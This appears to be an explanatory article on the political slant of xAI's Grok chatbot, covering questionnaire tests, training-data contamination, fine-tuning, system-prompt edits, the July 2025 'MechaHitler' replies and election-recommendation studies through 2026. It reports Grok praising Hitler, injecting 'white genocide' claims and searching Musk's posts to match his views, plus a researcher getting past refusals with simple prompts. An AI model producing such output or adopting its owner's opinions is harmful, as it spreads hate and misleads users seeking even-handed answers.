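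Rozado replied that the results leaned the same way across repeated runs, different chatbots and nearly all the tests. He measured how much each chatbot's score varied between runs as a share of its average, and the median was about 8%. A chatbot that averaged four points left would typically stray about a third of a point from that. This is good evidence that the scores are not random. It addresses the worry about individual questions less well, because answers that flip in opposite directions can cancel out over a long test, leaving the total almost unchanged.

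A test can also give consistent results while placing the political centre too far to one side. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, a 2023 retest with several of the same questionnaires, shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. ChatGPT scored 2.8% to the right on the Political Coordinates Test, which is almost neutral, but 30% to the left on the Political Compass. Rozado's use of 11 tests helps with this problem, but it can't remove a slant that most of them share.

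Rozado conceded more on the fixed list of answers. When he removed the closing phrase that pressed for a choice and changed some settings, the chatbots' political scores hardly changed, but more of their responses were invalid. Even in the main experiment, a third of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because it declined to take a position. The program kept asking, so the final score reflects answers GPT-4 gave after repeated prompting, when an ordinary user would often have seen a refusal. This matters a good deal for a comparison with Grok, which xAI promoted as willing to answer where others declined, because two chatbots could get the same score while behaving quite differently in conversation.

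By January 2025, Rozado accepted in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that the forced choice "does not accurately reflect typical users' interactions". He also found that when chatbots wrote freely about politicians, judges and journalists, their text was more positive about those on the left than those on the right. That result is harder to attribute to badly worded questions. Rozado later found Grok 3 closer to the centre than its rivals, which suggests the questionnaires can also detect differences between chatbots.

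Oremus also reports that some AI researchers fault these tests for missing the negative stereotypes about marginalised groups that chatbots, including ChatGPT, often produce. A model can choose progressive answers on the Political Compass and still write demeaning things about minorities, so its score is a poor guide to its other biases.

The evidence that early Grok leaned left on political questionnaires is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how far it leaned or how often a subscriber would have noticed.

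### Shared internet text

Musk and Rozado gave similar explanations for Grok's resemblance to ChatGPT. Rozado told Oremus that both models had probably learned from similar internet text, so similar answers "should perhaps not be too surprising". Musk blamed "woke nonsense" online, and later expanded on this in remarks quoted by Social Media Today. He wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish and a much smaller one of right-wing rubbish, because "The right doesn't write very much!"

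In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, Peterson gives a similar explanation but blames academic writing in particular. He trusts Musk, unlike OpenAI, not to add a further layer of virtue-signalling.

Musk blamed the internet for Grok's leftward lean, but in April he had accused OpenAI's programmers of training ChatGPT to lie. If ordinary web text could push xAI's chatbot to the left against its owner's wishes, it could have done the same to ChatGPT without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

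Rozado tested whether the lean came straight from the internet by giving the same questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. If it did, these models should already have shown it. They scored close to the centre, but so did random answers, and the base models' answers were often not far from random. About 42% of their responses were invalid, and when Rozado checked how GPT-3.5 had classified a sample of their answers, he agreed with only 56% of the classifications. He called the result suggestive but inconclusive, which seems right, because a model that can't follow the questions will look moderate.

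In his work on free writing, however, the base models did favour left-of-centre figures, noticeably but more mildly than the finished chatbots. Pretraining may therefore create a slight lean that fine-tuning strengthens or makes visible. Pretraining may also introduce other kinds of slant. Waight (2026) argues that state control of the media in many countries already influences chatbots' answers through the text they learn from.

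### Other chatbots' answers

Grok may also have learned some of its politics directly from ChatGPT. Soon after the December release, a user posted a reply in which Grok refused a request, saying it "goes against OpenAI's use case policy", as quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk's new Grok AI busted using OpenAI ChatGPT responses*. The Hindu reported that other users asked whether xAI had built Grok on OpenAI's code.

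Babuschkin replied that the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that "we accidentally picked up some of them when we trained Grok". He called the problem very rare, promised to fix it in later versions and said xAI had used no OpenAI code. The Daily Dot, which reported his reply, found many people unconvinced.

His account is plausible. By 2023 people had been posting ChatGPT's answers on websites for months, and a model that learned to imitate its refusals from those pages could also pick up its political leanings. Rozado's tests of base models provide little evidence about this, because the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families were trained on text that predates ChatGPT.

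A developer can also do this on purpose, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires access to the other model's answers but not to its code, so Babuschkin's denial about code did not rule it out, although he described what had happened as an accident.

Musk addressed the question under oath on April 30, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he first called this a "general practice" among AI companies and then said that xAI had "partly" done so, according to LatestLY. *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026), a dpa report carried by The Sun Daily, also said that he had admitted it. Neither report names a version of Grok, and xAI had released several generations of models by then, so the testimony does not establish that it distilled anything for Grok-1.

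Rozado considered the broader idea that developers everywhere had fine-tuned their models on ChatGPT's answers and so spread its politics. He thought it possible but would have been surprised if it explained all 24 chatbots. Grok had at least some contamination, as xAI admitted, but nobody outside the company knows how much this affected its political answers.

### Fine-tuning

The remaining possible cause is fine-tuning, and Rozado showed that it can shift a model's political leanings. He fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5. For RightWingGPT he used articles from magazines such as *National Review*, extracts from writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 itself had generated. This training data contained 31,848 passages and 6.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with the text used in pretraining. For LeftWingGPT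 he used similar material from *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and left-leaning authors. Both models moved clearly in the intended direction on the tests. The third version, DepolarizingGPT, ended up nearer the centre.

This does not show that fine-tuning caused Grok's lean, or that anyone at xAI or OpenAI wanted one. Rozado suggested that the instructions given to the people who rate answers, or the prevailing norms of their culture, might produce a lean by accident. For example, an instruction to be polite about minorities could also shift answers about taxation, though no one has traced how.

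The experiment weakens Musk's excuse. Even if Grok's lean came from the internet, a company with xAI's resources could correct for it at modest cost. Deciding what to correct towards is harder. Rozado built his moderate model from one think tank's publications, a book by one of its authors and answers that GPT-3.5 generated from their principles. Someone with a different idea of the middle would have built a different model. Oremus asked Musk and X what they were doing to alter Grok's politics, and whether this was the same thumb on the scale that Musk had accused OpenAI of using, but they did not respond.

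## Attempts to make Grok politically neutral, and what later tests found

By late 2024, about a year after Musk promised "immediate action", xAI was running a training project on what it called "political neutrality". Most of the public evidence about the project comes from Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a February 2025 report based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees.

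### What xAI told its tutors

xAI hires "tutors" to rate Grok's answers, which is part of fine-tuning. New tutors had to review a document with ten principles, among them "be unbiased", a warning against accepting popular narratives too readily and a ban on preaching to users. xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed subjects that Grok should not bring up unasked, including racism, Islamophobia and climate activism. Workers on the neutrality project wrote questions to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjusted its responses. They also taught it to be more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

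The rated sample answers show more clearly what xAI meant by "unbiased". Asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis, Grok listed several measures. xAI marked this as a violation because it left out the government's critics and so failed to give different viewpoints "equal value". Asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI marked that as a violation too, because the answer should have been "a hard yes". When Grok called the "one-drop rule", which classed Americans with a single Black ancestor as Black, antiquated and overly simplistic, xAI rated the answer "a shining example of what Grok should be".

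xAI asked for a second viewpoint in one case, objected to a qualification in another and praised a plain verdict in the third. Each rating is defensible on its own, but a tutor could not tell from "be unbiased" how to treat a new question, and would have had to guess which questions xAI regarded as settled.

Four workers told Business Insider they thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one said "we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked in the industry before, called the training "very normal work". All spoke anonymously, and xAI did not respond to the publication.

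### The prompt edits of 2025

xAI also edited Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025, and several of the edits went wrong.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had no part in the edit and that xAI had reversed it.

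In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with no evidence, in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Musk's complaints escalated in June, when he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Musk Watch, a newsletter critical of him, recorded another occasion when he told the chatbot that its sourcing was terrible and that it would be updated that week. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. CBS News noted that it is unclear whether xAI trained on any of them.

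xAI changed Grok's prompt around July 6. According to Fortune (2025), xAI had already told Grok in May not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

### The Hitler posts

People on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On July 8, 2025, Grok wrote in these replies that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and it adopted the name "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the replies that evening and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction.

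Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces a longer account that xAI gave on July 11. xAI said an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. It said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its values and to reinforce any hatred already in the thread.

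This explanation is plausible, since a model that matches the tone of an extremist thread will tend to produce more extremism. But outsiders could not check it. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, did not appear in the prompt history the company had published. xAI had promised openness two months earlier.

xAI issued new instructions on July 11, telling Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

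### From misinformation to fertility

That July, Grok changed an answer after Musk complained about it. A user had asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk wrote, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day Grok answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to keep the population steady, an issue Musk has long campaigned about.

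Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which quotes the exchange, attributes Grok's political changes mainly to fine-tuning, but an overnight change looks more like an edit to the prompt.

Both answers are contestable opinions, whereas "vaccines cause autism" is a false factual claim. Which threat is "biggest" depends on what someone values and how they weigh distant risks against near ones. The fix replaced the first opinion with Musk's own. By his earlier standard for matters of opinion, Grok could have described several threats and who worries about each.

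### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times' *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image* measured the effect of the edits using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, which lets other software query the model directly. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the reporters attached the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which let them compare May's instructions with July's.

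By July 11, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes.

The mixed result makes sense given how a prompt works. The instructions that journalists quoted covered Grok's attitude and sources, but not its positions on issues such as taxes or abortion. The model therefore had to infer what a politically incorrect sceptic of the media would say about each issue, using associations learned in training, which may not all favour the same political side. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times that "it's not that easy to control," according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

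One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. That answer prompted Musk's remark about legacy media. Under the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Deaths and incidents are different measures, so both statements could in principle be true, but each alone would give readers a very different impression of which side had been more violent.

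The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the prompt caused most of the slant in the public version, and that the tutors' work had not yet moved the underlying model far from its rivals. Most tests put those rivals left of centre, however, so the business version was probably not fully neutral.

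### Tests of centrist answers

Musk did not define "politically neutral" when he made his promise, and people use the phrase in at least four ways. A neutral chatbot might give centrist answers, present both sides, decline to recommend one, or state the facts accurately regardless of which side they support. The tests of 2025 and 2026 measured different things, which is a large part of why their results for Grok look contradictory.

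In 2025 Rozado gave the latest models four popular political tests and found that they were still left of centre, though Grok 3 was closer to the middle on average. Later that year Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, copying the wording of Rozado's earlier prompts and asking every question three times. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's earlier testing, while no other mainstream chatbot had changed much. But on Pew's quiz Grok was still on the left, as an "establishment liberal", a label it had also received on a quiz in December 2023.

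The results also depend on where the centre is. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks told Wired in February 2025 that models should adapt to the user, including a slight bias towards Trump "because he won the popular vote". On that view the centre moves with each election, so a chatbot could become less neutral even if its answers stayed the same.

### Tests of whether Grok presents both sides

In a 2025 study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, including xAI. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. People preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party.

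The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how a reporter sorted each answer by whether it gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments appear in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
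|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more answers with only right-leaning arguments than any other model did, but it gave even more with only left-leaning arguments. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second viewpoint. Anthropic objected that people do not use its product this way. The Post also queried the models through their APIs with a short prompt of its own, so it probably tested something closer to the business version of Grok than to the one on X, and could have missed a slant that xAI's public prompt adds.

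The results depend heavily on the test method. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, was the most conservative model in the Brookings questionnaires, yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias, but that figure includes ordinary traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics.

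Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with xAI, have each developed a political bias test. Brookings criticised both companies for disclosing too little for outsiders to know what their tests measured or whether a developer could game them.

### Tests of whether Grok takes a side

On election day in November 2025, users posted screenshots of Grok recommending every Democrat on a sample Virginia ballot. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, reported a similar result for a California ballot measure in *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025).

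A year later the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, got nearly the opposite result. On October 21, 2026, they asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. They asked about each race three times through the API, with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging.

Headlines such as International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) slightly misstate the result. The 92% leaves out refusals and minor candidates, as the counts in the Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, make clear. Out of all 1,437 answers from each model, the breakdown was:

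| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Independent or other | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |
| Refusal | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |

That is still a very strong lean in both models. For Grok, much of it seems to have come from web search. In a smaller test of 30 races without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT picked the Democrat in 24. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when Grok could search, it cited X in 41% of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely fixed in its training, while Grok's depended on what it looked up. The result was similar in a larger test without search,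 in which the researchers also supplied the candidates' names and parties, with Grok refusing all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

This helps reconcile Convovo's result with the Post's. The Post asked about issues and counted arguments, whereas Convovo required Grok to name a candidate and let it search for one. A model that tends to give left-of-centre answers can still recommend Republicans if it relies on conservative voter guides.

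The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused the same question, but Parikh got around the refusals with simple prompts. Convovo also found that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens of input that the researchers could not read or remove. These may be hidden instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows whether they concern politics.

Grok 4.3 came first of five models in a related test by Vetto, a company that publishes its own benchmarks. Vetto tested whether models stayed neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user, in 54 scenarios. Grok passed 72% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most even-handed model in the Post's test, came last with 30%.

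### Accuracy

None of these tests measures whether Grok's political answers are true, though Musk had promised truth first. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the 2025 study, told the Post that most political questions have no answer that everyone can know to be true, because answering them takes values as well as facts.

Balance and accuracy can also conflict. The Decoder noted that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test contradict scientific consensus, so a chatbot that gave them equal space would be more balanced but less truthful. Gemini was the only model in the test to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory for its resources, which a reader might find either thorough or alarming.

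### Balanced, or closer to Musk?

Musk has said that Grok should be "politically neutral", but by 2026 he and xAI were promoting it for taking sides. In *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson told Miller (2026) that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk praised it as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked if America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude had said yes, and Gemini had called the question complex. Other users compared yes-or-no answers on whether Trump was right to authorise that year's strike on Iran. Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Gemini and Claude declined to choose. A flat answer is good when a question is factual, but whether a military strike was right is not a factual question.

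Critics say that xAI moved Grok towards its owner's views. In a speech on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing progressive views on their users. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance seemed to spare the one developer "who's been caught doing it".

The fertility answer supports the charge, and so does the behaviour of Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the Hitler posts. When AFP asked it whether humans should colonise Mars, it began by looking up Musk's latest posts on the subject. The researcher Jeremy Howard found that it did the same when he asked whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that is right,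 Musk's opinions could reach users without anyone at xAI writing them into the prompt.

xAI did not defend this. It told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. In a note in the prompt, it wrote that following its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

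The charge does not fit all the evidence. Kambhampati observed that Grok still criticised Musk and his positions every day. Grok also gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of the Post's test, which would be unlikely if it simply repeated Musk. On trans rights, however, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public stance. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened on certain topics. That suspicion is reasonable, but one matching answer is weak evidence for it. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, did not respond to the Post.
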